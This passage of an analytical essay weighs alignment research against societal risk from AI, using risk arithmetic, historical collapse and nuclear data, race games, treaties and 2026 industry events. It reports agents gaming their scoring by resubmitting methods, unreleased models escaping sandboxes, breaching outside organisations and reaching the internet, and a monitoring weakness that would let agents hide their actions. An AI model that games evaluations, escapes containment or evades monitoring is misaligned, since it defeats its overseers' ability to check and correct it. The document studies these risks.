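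A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. If a model rose from 0.4 to 0.7 on a test where 1 is perfect, the method closed half the gap. The researchers combined the scores from three to five tests as a geometric mean, so an agent couldn't succeed by neglecting one of them. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of 0. The researchers also rejected any method that significantly weakened the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. They didn't let agents copy answers from stronger models, and they kept one test for each failure hidden.

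The agents made progress on all ten failures, and their top method beat the original model on the hidden test every time. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also improved behaviour in nearly all the simulated conversations the researchers ran with Petri, an auditing tool designed to provoke bad behaviour.

The researchers also asked 28 people, who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years, for their own ideas, and gave each up to eight hours. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents found a better idea than the best human one, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap, while the human researchers closed 20 per cent. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the people earned $150 an hour.

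The researchers also tried something closer to the full plan, in which a weaker AI aligns a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 per cent on an audit of all ten failures. The released version, with its full alignment training, scores 72 per cent.

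The results are impressive, but the comparison with people is uneven, and Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct contest. The people had one attempt and couldn't revise it, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. The researchers also didn't test whether the improvements survive a lot of further training on other tasks.

The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in case it scored higher by chance. None of the cheating the researchers found affected the methods they reported. Chen and colleagues note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one might tamper with the scoring.

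The study's biggest limitation is that it covered only failures that people already knew how to measure. When the agents trained against only one test, the improvement didn't carry over to others, so the method depends on people having several good tests, which nobody has for failures that haven't appeared yet.

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, think automated alignment could go badly wrong in such cases. Researchers can't give a superintelligence the chance to seize power to see whether it would, so they have to judge from indirect evidence, such as how it behaves in tests or how weaker models behave. People may consistently misjudge this evidence. If agents learn to produce research that people approve of, their remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones people don't notice. This could happen even if no agent is trying to deceive anybody.

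Combining the evidence is also hard. Suppose five safety tests each miss a dangerous system one time in five. If the tests are independent, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases. But if there is a 5 per cent chance that the tests share a flaw that makes them all miss it, they will all fail at least once in 20 cases. Agents with the same training are likely to share flaws. Small errors also add up over generations. A plan with a 98 per cent chance of success at each handover has only an 82 per cent chance of succeeding at ten in a row.

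The August study can't settle these worries, because it deliberately excluded the kind of task they concern. It does bear on Nielsen's argument, though perhaps not in the way alignment-first researchers would like. If agents can correct measurable failures for $4 an hour, human researchers have less reason to spend their careers on them. That leaves people with the part of alignment that is hardest to measure and hardest for companies to advertise.

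### Comparing the two risks

A simple formula shows what the two sides disagree about. Let *m* be the probability that misaligned AI causes a catastrophe. Let *s* be the probability that the structure of society causes one if alignment succeeds, whether through the cultist's virus, gradual disempowerment or a tyrant with obedient machines. Then

total risk = *m* + (1 − *m*)*s*.

The factor (1 − *m*) is needed because *s* matters only if misalignment hasn't already caused the catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that *m* is 0.2 and *s* is 0.3. The total is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44. Halving *m* reduces it to 0.37, while halving *s* reduces it to 0.32, so the work on society would do more good.

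This result depends on the values of *m* and *s*. Halving *m* lowers the total by *m*(1 − *s*)/2, and halving *s* lowers it by *s*(1 − *m*)/2, so halving *m* lowers it more exactly when *m* is larger than *s*. Someone who thinks *m* is 0.9 therefore has a good reason to work on alignment. If *s* is still 0.3, halving *m* would cut the total from 0.93 to about 0.62, while halving *s* would cut it to about 0.92.

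The comparison also assumes that halving either risk is equally feasible. If the money that would halve *m* could reduce *s* by only a tenth, spending it on alignment would cut the original total to 0.37, while spending it on society would cut it only to about 0.42. Timing matters too. Halving *s* lowers the total by 0.12 and halving *m* lowers it by 0.07, so if the alignment work is sure to be ready in time, the social reform needs at least a 58 per cent chance (0.07/0.12) of being ready in time to match its expected reduction in risk.

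The most important assumption is that work on one risk leaves the other alone. Hardly anybody in this debate believes that. The last three rows of this table use further invented figures to show what happens without it:

| What the work achieves | *m* | *s* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Halves *m* | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Halves *s* | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Halves *m*, and aligned AI helps people cooperate | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
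| Halves *m*, but also speeds up AI and strains institutions | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Halves *s*, and developers take more care as a result | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.28 |

If aligned AI helps people cooperate, as the alignment-first researchers hope, halving *m* becomes better than halving *s*. If Nielsen is right that alignment work speeds up dangerous capabilities, a successful alignment programme could leave the world worse off. With these figures, that happens once the programme pushes *s* above about 0.38. Better institutions might also lower *m*, since developers who were not racing would have more time to test their systems.

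The line between the two risks therefore depends partly on how catastrophes are classified. If a company releases a misaligned system because it fears a rival, the formula counts the catastrophe under *m*, although competition was part of the cause.

### What a safety researcher should do

Nielsen suggests that researchers ask whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or strengthens the rest of society. He recommends work on governance, on defensive technology, and on pausing or slowing AI, and says that in practice this mostly excludes alignment work. He admits he doesn't see a complete route to safety this way.

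Kulveit and colleagues would start by measuring human influence. Researchers could track AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, count how many major company decisions AI makes, and watch whether laws are becoming too complex for people to follow. They also want research on "ecosystem alignment", which means keeping a whole society of people and machines responsive to human values.

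After the August study, researchers who put alignment first should spend less of their own time on failures that agents can already correct. Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying how training on tasks that people can check affects behaviour on tasks they can't, and how to break uncheckable questions into parts that people can judge. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict which new failures the next generation of AI will have, using earlier generations as practice. Chen's proposal can be tested within a year or two, unlike most in this field.

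Alignment-first researchers should conclude that *m* is low, and that the next person to join them would be more useful elsewhere, if a run of predictions of that kind proves accurate and alignment methods keep working on tasks people find hard to judge. They should conclude the same if there is evidence that well-aligned systems are spreading while ordinary people's influence keeps falling.

Those who put society first should reconsider if people keep their influence as machines take over their work. A country where citizens earned little and paid hardly any tax, but could still vote out their government and change its policies, would be strong evidence against gradual disempowerment. Nielsen should also reconsider if companies neglect research on hidden aims in AI systems, because his advice assumes that the market funds alignment. A system that passed every audit and then deceived its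 developers should concern everyone who puts society first, because a regulator relying on the same audits would have approved it.

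## Whether present institutions make catastrophe nearly certain

The probabilities used to compare alignment with social reform were invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Schmachtenberger nevertheless writes on Civilization Emerging that any civilisation that doesn't deal with the generator functions will "inexorably self-terminate". On that view, people who work within present institutions can only postpone catastrophe. If the danger is serious but catastrophe isn't inevitable, ordinary reform might be enough.

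### What certainty requires

The hazard rate is the probability that a catastrophe happens in a given year, if it has not happened before. If it is the same number *h* every year, the chance of surviving *T* years is (1 − *h*)ᵀ. It may also change from year to year. The table compares two constant hazards with two that start at about 1 per cent and fall:

| Yearly hazard | Survive 100 years | Survive 1,000 years | Survive for ever |
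|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent, constant | 90% | 37% | 0 |
| 1 per cent, constant | 37% | 0.004% | 0 |
| 1 per cent, falling by 2 per cent of itself each year | 65% | 61% | 61% |
| 1/(100 + *t*) in year *t* | 50% | 9% | 0 |

Unless some single year is certain to be fatal, catastrophe is certain only if the yearly hazards add up without limit. In the third row they total 0.01/0.02 = 0.5 over all future years, so the chance of surviving indefinitely is about e^(−0.5), or 61 per cent. In the last row the hazard also falls towards zero, but so slowly that the total grows without limit.

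Any constant hazard makes catastrophe nearly certain in the very long run, so "inexorably" would be true of a perfectly designed civilisation as well. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that natural dangers such as asteroids have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of killing humanity each year. Even a risk this small adds up over enough years. Schmachtenberger's claim therefore means little unless he gives a timeframe.

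The philosopher David Thorstad quotes two estimates of the risk by 2100 in *High risk, low reward*. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at one in six, and participants at a 2008 Oxford conference gave human extinction a median chance of 19 per cent. Spread evenly over the years, each estimate comes to about 0.23 per cent a year. If that rate stayed the same, the chance of avoiding such a catastrophe for a thousand years would be about 10 per cent.

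These are opinions, though, and uncertainty about the hazard makes it harder to justify calling catastrophe nearly certain. Someone who thinks the annual hazard for the next thousand years is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent should put the chance of surviving that period at about 45 per cent, nearly all of it from the lower figure.

### Nuclear close calls

Several incidents might have started a nuclear war by mistake. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By one account, the captain ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In November 1979, a training simulation of a Soviet attack appeared on live American warning screens. In September 1983, Soviet satellites mistook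 sunlight on clouds for American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm.

People disagree about how close these incidents came to nuclear war. The submarine story relies heavily on recollections published decades later, and other witnesses doubt that the captain gave such an order. In 1979 American officers took only minutes to check their other sensors and find no missiles. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors would probably have waited for radar to confirm the attack. Optimists conclude that the safeguards worked. Pessimists reply that the result might have been different with a more nervous officer or at a time of greater international tension.

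The disagreement greatly affects the estimated hazard rate. Suppose there were ten such incidents in 80 years. If each had a 1 in 10 chance of starting a war, the hazard averaged about 1.25 per cent a year, but if the chance was 1 in 1,000, it averaged about 0.0125 per cent. The list of known incidents is also probably incomplete, since governments keep such things secret.

A nuclear war might also fall well short of extinction, although it could easily pass Bostrom's lower threshold for devastation. The danger can shrink without a new civilisation. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 now. The danger may not have fallen in proportion, because a false alarm can start a war even when arsenals are small.

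### What survivors can learn from surviving

Eighty years without a nuclear catastrophe is weak evidence of safety, because anyone who looks back at history has survived it and could only see a record of survival.

Suppose 1,000 planets each have a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction and another 1,000 each have a 0.01 per cent risk. After 80 years, about 448 of the dangerous planets and 992 of the safer ones still have inhabitants, and every one of those planets has a record of 80 years of survival. Philosophers disagree about what the inhabitants should conclude from that record. Some would count the surviving planets and say that it favours the safer kind by 992 to 448, or about 2.2 to 1. Others would say it favours neither, because the inhabitants couldn't have found themselves on a dead planet. On either view, the record is at best weak evidence that a planet is safe.

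Some evidence is less affected by survivorship bias. A war that killed a billion people would leave billions of witnesses, so the absence of such a war is a fairer guide to risk than the absence of extinction. People also survive near misses and small disasters, so they can count them. The estimate of natural risk draws on how long other mammal species usually last, which doesn't depend on whether humans survived.

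Comparisons with other species can also mislead. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) notes that horseshoe crabs have lasted over 450 million years and *Homo sapiens* only about 300,000. He suggests that general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that threatens the species that has it. He doesn't claim that humanity is doomed. But horseshoe crabs are on his list because they survived, and most species without general intelligence have gone extinct. His theory would also be a problem for Schmachtenberger, because new institutions wouldn't make people less intelligent.

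### Earlier collapses

Schmachtenberger links the fragility of complicated systems to "how all previous civilizations failed". The best-known recent study of such failures is *Goliath's Curse* (2025) by Luke Kemp, Cremer's co-author. Kemp draws on an index that estimates the lifespans of more than 440 societies over five thousand years, according to the book's description on Hoopla. His main figures, as quoted in Kirkus Reviews, are that states lasted 326 years on average and the largest states only 155.

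If a state's risk of ending is the same every year, an average lifespan of 326 years implies a risk of about 0.3 per cent a year, and an average of 155 years implies more than 0.6 per cent. The difference gives some support to people who worry about size and concentrated power. In a review for *Foreign Affairs*, Ikenberry (2026) lists causes of collapse from the book, including territorial overreach, inequality, corruption and environmental damage. These are largely failures of institutions, so they also give some support to that worry.

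But the end of a state is a much smaller event than the end of humanity. When the western Roman empire fell, farmers went on farming, and people in China hardly noticed. Kemp thinks some collapses, such as Somalia's, even left people better off. His figures support a prediction of global catastrophe only if today's states would fail together and be unable to recover. Penguin, his publisher, says he argues that a future collapse will probably be "global, swift and irreversible". Evidence from ancient states can't settle this, because they weren't interdependent in the way modern states are. Peace Magazine's review calls the section on the future the weakest part of the book, partly for this reason.

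The data also have selection problems. New Space Economy (2025) notes that historians can study collapses that left records more easily than societies that quietly reformed their way out of danger. Leaving out those societies makes reform look rarer than it was. Leaving out short-lived states that left no records would instead make the average lifespan look too long. Researchers also have to allow for the unknown number of years that existing states have left.

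If every earlier civilisation failed, whether ruled by chiefs, emperors, priests or parliaments, that would be evidence against civilisations in general, including redesigned ones. Landry wants a civilisation that lasts a thousand years, but a state with Kemp's average hazard would have only about a 5 per cent chance of lasting that long. To show that present institutions are the problem, a historian would have to find civilisations that lasted much longer and explain why.

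### Whether growth makes people safer

Economists have tried to work out whether the hazard should rise or fall as societies get richer. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model, it depends only on which technologies exist. If people face a 0.2 per cent risk of catastrophe each year for a century before they invent good defences, they have an 82 per cent chance of surviving that century. If they develop everything twice as fast, they spend 50 years in danger and their chance rises to 90 per cent. If they stop inventing halfway, the danger never ends. Going back to the technology of 1924 might be safer for a while, but people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

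This assumes that safety lies ahead, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a reason to expect it. In their second model, people can give up some consumption to reduce the danger:

hazard = constant × *A*^α × *x*^β

Here *A* is the level of technology and *x* is the fraction of possible consumption that people keep. In the main example, where α = 1 and β = 2, doubling the technology doubles the hazard, while giving up half of possible consumption cuts it to a quarter. A society that doubled its technology and kept its old standard of living could therefore halve its hazard.

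A poor society gives up no consumption for safety, because food and housing matter more to it than a small risk, so its hazard rises with technology. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so they give up some consumption for safety. The hazard therefore rises at first and later falls, a pattern Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve that economists have proposed for pollution.

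The hazard may still fall too slowly for people to have any chance of surviving for ever. In this model they have such a chance only if γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, is greater than 1. The main example sets γ at 1.5 and today's hazard at about 0.1 per cent. The hazard rises for about another 25 years and then declines, in the long run by about 0.4 per cent a year, which gives people about a 65 per cent chance of surviving for ever. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by only 0.7 percentage points, so even in this example the speed of progress matters much less than whether people spend on safety.

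The economist Charles Jones asks how much danger people would accept in return for growth. SIEPR's *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise* describes a case in which AI makes people 50 times richer over 40 years, with a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everybody, or about one chance in three overall. People whose well-being rises with the logarithm of their consumption (γ = 1) would take the gamble. Jones finds that the answer changes sharply if γ is 2 or more, because well-being then has a ceiling. Someone already at 90 per cent of that ceiling wouldn't risk more than a 10 per cent chance of death even for unlimited wealth. If most people are closer to the logarithmic case, a society with no multipolar traps might still choose a very dangerous path.

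### When faster growth is more dangerous

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's optimism depends on a planner who makes the best choice for everyone. Schmachtenberger denies that anyone is in a position to do this, and present spending supports his view. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, or roughly one dollar in every million of output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the effort, since it leaves out regulation and work with several purposes. But Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on AI risk alone would be justified in most of his scenarios, even if people cared nothing about future generations. If the actual figure were a thousand times Ord's estimate, it would still be only about a tenth of that.

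*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* mentions two signs of the predicted shift towards safety, the rising share of spending that goes to health and the growth of research into alternative energy. But health spending is a poor guide to spending on shared protection, because people buy health care mostly for themselves.

If policy doesn't respond, faster growth can be fatal. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed timetable. After *t* years, these measures divide the yearly hazard by (1 + *t*)², while technology multiplies it by (1 + *t*)^*k*. If *k* is below 1, the yearly hazards add up to a finite total, which leaves a chance of survival. If faster growth raises *k* above 1, the total grows without limit and nobody survives in the end.

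The result also depends on whether the danger comes from having a technology or from developing it. Suppose the hazard in any year is proportional to the speed of development raised to the power ζ. Doubling the speed halves the time spent on each advance and multiplies the hazard in each year by 2^ζ, so it multiplies the total risk by 2^(ζ − 1). The total risk halves if ζ is 0, stays the same if ζ is 1 and doubles if ζ is 2. Someone who thinks of invention as drawing balls from Bostrom's urn should probably choose 1, since each draw is equally dangerous however quickly the next one follows. In that case stopping altogether is safest. A good policy response makes faster development safer in this model too, but only once people have begun to pay for protection.

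Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude in the 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* that, if some risky technology already exists, the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x-risk and growth* objected that stopping growth may be better if the risk is low today and would rise to a high peak later. Whether it is better depends on how far ahead one looks. A society that stopped permanently at an annual risk of 0.01 per cent would have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years, but almost no chance of lasting 100,000.

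### When high risk makes prevention less valuable

Thorstad uses similar arithmetic to challenge a claim made by many people who think the risk is high, that preventing an existential catastrophe is astronomically valuable because so many future people depend on it. If every century is as dangerous as they think this one is, there probably won't be many future centuries for those people to live in.

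In his simplest model, each century is equally valuable and equally risky. People who get through this century can expect five centuries, counting this one, if the risk is 20 per cent per century, and 50 if it is 2 per cent. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent, gains 2 per cent of five centuries, or a tenth of a century. Cutting it from 2 to 1.8 per cent gains 0.2 per cent of 50 centuries, which is the same amount. A tenth of a century of human life is a great deal, but it isn't astronomical, and the gain is no larger when the risk is higher.

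The same cut is worth far more if the danger is brief. If the risk is 20 per cent per century for two centuries and 0.1 per cent per century afterwards, the cut is worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the value drops back to about a tenth of a century, because humanity would almost certainly die out before the period ended.

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far so soon. Greater unity, for example, would make governments care about more people, but several countries already have at least 5 per cent of the world's population. A world government would therefore protect at most 20 times as many people as each of them does, which he considers far too small a change. He sets aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the danger.

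Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model is one reply. Thorstad had criticised Aschenbrenner's original version for treating consumption as the source of danger, when most people who expect a catastrophe blame technology. The newer model treats technology as the source, but it doesn't resolve Thorstad's other objection, that real societies underspend on protection that everyone shares.

Another reply is that even a modest chance of a short dangerous period matters. A 10 per cent chance that the two-century scenario is true adds 1.6 centuries to the expected value of the cut, which is 16 times the value in the simplest model.

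People alive today also have reasons of their own to reduce the risk. Jones calculates that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Shulman and Thornley argue that the cost-benefit analysis governments already use would justify spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Thorstad could accept all this, since he denies only that the value of reducing the risk is astronomical.

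His argument favours civilisation design in one way. A vaccine stockpile that lowers the risk for one century achieves little in his model, while a permanent fall in risk from 20 per cent to 0.1 per cent per century would raise humanity's expected future from four centuries to 999. But the reform would have to last, because institutions that removed all risk for three centuries and then collapsed would add only three centuries to that expected future.

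### The gap between dangerous and nearly certain

The close calls and the low spending on protection are good reasons to call the present arrangement dangerous, but a claim of near certainty needs much stronger support. A 95 per cent chance of catastrophe within a century would require an average hazard of about 3 per cent a year, roughly 13 times the rate implied by Ord's estimate. Over a thousand years, an average of 0.3 per cent a year would produce the same chance, so Schmachtenberger could defend near certainty over that period without being much more pessimistic than Ord. But he would also have to show that the hazard won't fall over those centuries unless people replace the whole system.

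He would also have to say what counts as keeping the structure. If he says the structure has changed whenever a treaty or a safety law lowers the hazard, his claim is true by definition and gives no reason to prefer a new civilisation to a series of treaties.

AI may be where the hazard is both highest and least certain. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, starts from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which people have a 75 per cent chance of permanently losing control of AI during an 18-month race from systems that automate software engineering to systems that outperform top experts at nearly everything. That averages nearly 8 per cent a month. In Gan's model, a company can cut the total chance from 75 to 8 per cent, with no other change in society, by first putting its computing power into safety research and finishing up to a year late.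 But the result requires safety research to reach a minimum productivity. Nobody has measured how much a month of such research lowers the hazard, so this input, like Gan's others, is a judgement.

Some of the missing data would be fairly inexpensive to collect. Governments could release their records of nuclear false alarms, including minor ones, so that researchers could see how many safeguards failed each time. Laboratories that handle dangerous viruses, and companies that train AI, could report accidents and near misses per experiment, as airlines do per flight. If the rate falls as the work expands, the total hazard may be falling. Historians who list societies that collapsed could also list those that reformed in time.

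The most useful test of Schmachtenberger's theory would compare organisations that do the same dangerous work under different pressures. If laboratories racing a rival have many more near misses than equally skilled laboratories that aren't racing, and safety rules do little to close the gap, rivalry is probably as dangerous as he says. If ordinary inspections close most of the gap, existing institutions can greatly reduce the hazard.

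## Whether competing developers and states can restrain AI

Inspections make dangerous work safer only if developers accept them or a government imposes them, and every developer would prefer that only its rivals had to slow down. A game with invented numbers shows when competitors would hold back anyway. Two equally good laboratories compete for a prize worth 100. If both are cautious, or both rush, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. If only one rushes, it has an 80 per cent chance. Each laboratory that rushes adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a disaster. A disaster cancels the prize and causes each laboratory a further loss of *L*.

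A laboratory that rushes alone can expect 0.9 × 80 − 0.1*L*, or 72 − 0.1*L*, compared with 50 if it stays cautious. If its rival is already rushing, it can expect 40 − 0.2*L* by joining in and 18 − 0.1*L* by holding back. In both cases it gains 22 − 0.1*L* by rushing, so rushing is the better choice only when *L* is below 220.

| What the laboratories do | Payoffs if *L* = 100 | Payoffs if *L* = 300 |
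|---|---|---|
| Both are cautious | 50 each | 50 each |
| One rushes | 62 for the one that rushes, 8 for the other | 42 for the one that rushes, −12 for the other |
| Both rush | 20 each | −20 each |

When *L* is 100, both rush and get 20, though they could have had 50. When *L* is 300, each does better by being cautious whatever the other does, so they need neither a treaty nor mutual trust. The technology and the competition are the same in both columns. If two laboratories wrongly think *L* is 100, convincing them that it is 300 removes their incentive to rush.

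But both laboratories have to be convinced of the danger. If *L* is 300 and one laboratory believes that rushing adds only 5 percentage points of risk, it expects 0.95 × 80 − 0.05 × 300 = 61 from rushing alone. It therefore rushes, and its worried rival faces the risk of disaster with little chance of the prize. Hostility can also bring the trap back. If a laboratory counts its rival's victory as a loss of *E*, rushing is worth another 0.32*E* to it, because it lowers the rival's chance of winning by 32 percentage points. With *L* at 300, any *E* above 25 makes the laboratory rush.

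Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, studied a similar race with any number of teams. Each team has a random level of ability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins, and it then avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level. Enmity, *e*, is 0 if teams don't mind who wins and 1 if they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If nobody knows how able any team is, including their own, the chance of disaster among *n* teams is

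1 − μ/(*en*),

or zero if μ is at least *en*. With μ and *e* both at 1, that comes to 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five. Halving the enmity reduces these to zero and 60 per cent. Armstrong and his co-authors therefore recommend building trust and merging teams.

In the 2013 model, knowledge can also be dangerous. If the two hostile teams learn their own abilities, or everybody's, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, takes more safety shortcuts. This is compatible with the lesson of the simpler game because the two models are about different kinds of knowledge. Everyone in the 2013 model already knows exactly how much risk each shortcut adds, and they learn who is ahead. Rivals should therefore share evidence of danger and be more careful about sharing their progress. This is difficult when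 the same information reveals both, since a report that a new AI model has broken out of its test environment is evidence of danger and of progress.

### Three treaties

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty on CFCs, is the most encouraging precedent. Every member of the United Nations has joined it, and countries have stopped making about 99 per cent of the chemicals it controls. Developing countries got an extra ten years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to pay for it. Members also agreed not to trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, so a country that refused to join lost customers and suppliers.

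In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, although governments were reporting almost no production. Because the gas drifted across borders, monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan could trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

Nuclear non-proliferation has a more mixed record. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, and South Africa dismantled the six bombs it had built. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea joined, left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while international inspectors were visiting its declared sites. The treaty also did little to restrain the countries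 that were already ahead. It took effect in 1970, but the superpowers kept enlarging their arsenals until the mid-1980s.

The Biological Weapons Convention shows how an agreement that relies on promises can fail. The United States gave up biological weapons on its own in 1969, and the convention, which has no inspectors, banned them for all its members from 1975. The Soviet Union had helped to draft the convention, but it secretly expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. Some of the scientists involved later said they had assumed that the Americans were cheating too. The United States kept to its decision, but this didn't persuade the Soviet Union to stop, and there were no inspections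 to reassure either side.

In the game, no fine can deter rushing unless inspectors catch some cheats. With *L* at 100, a laboratory gains 12 by rushing. A fine of 20 would deter rushing if inspectors caught more than 60 per cent of cheats, and a fine of 120 would do so if they caught more than 10 per cent.

Limits on AI would be harder to verify than limits on uranium, but easier than limits on anthrax. A large data centre uses as much electricity as a city, so it is hard to hide, but an inspector inside it can't tell by looking whether the chips are training a dangerous model or recommending films.

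### Managing a shared resource

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had long managed fisheries, forests and irrigation systems without a central authority. One case in her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) is the fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where fishers had fought over the best spots. They named all the spots and began drawing lots for them each September. Each boat moves one spot east every day until January, and one spot west every day after that, so everyone gets a turn at the good ones. Anyone who goes to the wrong spot will find the crew whose turn it is, and that crew will object.

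Ostrom found eight conditions that long-lasting arrangements tended to share. AI met few of them at the end of 2026:

| Ostrom's condition | The position for advanced AI |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | Partly met: few companies can train the largest models, but anyone can copy a model whose makers publish it |
| Rules that suit local circumstances | Disputed: rules for giant companies may not suit small ones |
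| Users help to make the rules | The leading companies do, but most of the people they put at risk don't |
| Monitors who answer to the users | Just beginning, with outside evaluators whom the companies invite |
| Penalties that start small and grow | Missing from the companies' voluntary agreements |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Missing, apart from a planned warning channel between two governments |
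| Authorities let users organise themselves | Uncertain, because competition law may forbid rivals from agreeing to slow down |
| Several layers of organisation for a large resource | Hardly begun internationally |

The table leaves out another difference from Alanya, which is that AI rivals may not deal with one another for long enough to work out rules and punish cheats. The fishers took about ten years to get their system right, and they would all be back the next morning, so a cheat had a lot to lose. If the first company or country to build a superintelligence wins everything, nobody will be able to punish it later. If AI instead spreads slowly among many competitors, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, the competitors will keep dealing with one another and could build up something like Alanya's rules. Whether rivals can cooperate over AI therefore depends partly on whether it is a normal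 technology.

### The companies in 2026

Developers promised restraint through much of 2026 and sometimes practised it, but early in the year Anthropic weakened an existing promise. It had said it would pause development if its safeguards weren't good enough. In February it rewrote the policy, and Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The promise had bound only Anthropic, which could change it at will. If two companies followed the new policy and neither had a significant lead, both would continue development.

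In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some AI training after security incidents involving their own models, and each set the terms of its pause and decided when to end it. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported the following month that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. One part of the training stopped for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its largest planned training run had to wait until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) said that the company had stopped outside cybersecurity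 evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace in the space of nine hours. But they did not agree on a speed that anybody could check. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, pointed out that any of the companies could have slowed down at any time, and named competition, profit and President Trump's opposition as the obstacles to slowing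 down together.

Eight days later one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, in the best publicly documented pause of that year. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its own research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed what they found, resumed training on 1 October and announced the resumption on 23 October.

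Outsiders could check some of this, but not enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes an earlier pilot review by two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. The review shows that outside evaluators can find serious problems when a company gives them access. It also shows how hard it would be to inspect AI under a treaty, since a developer can't prove to others what its agents did without being able to see everything they do.

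On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. An auditor could check whether a company had done these things, but the accord is voluntary, and no court can punish a company for ignoring it. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's essay.

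By then the companies were asking more urgently. In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". He wanted Congress to require risk assessments, independent audits and embedded evaluators, and to let the government block a training run or a release. He also suggested that companies should have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. If a company now takes six months to develop each generation and immediately uses each model to develop the next, a 90-day wait could stretch the cycle to nine months and cut the number of generations each year by a third.

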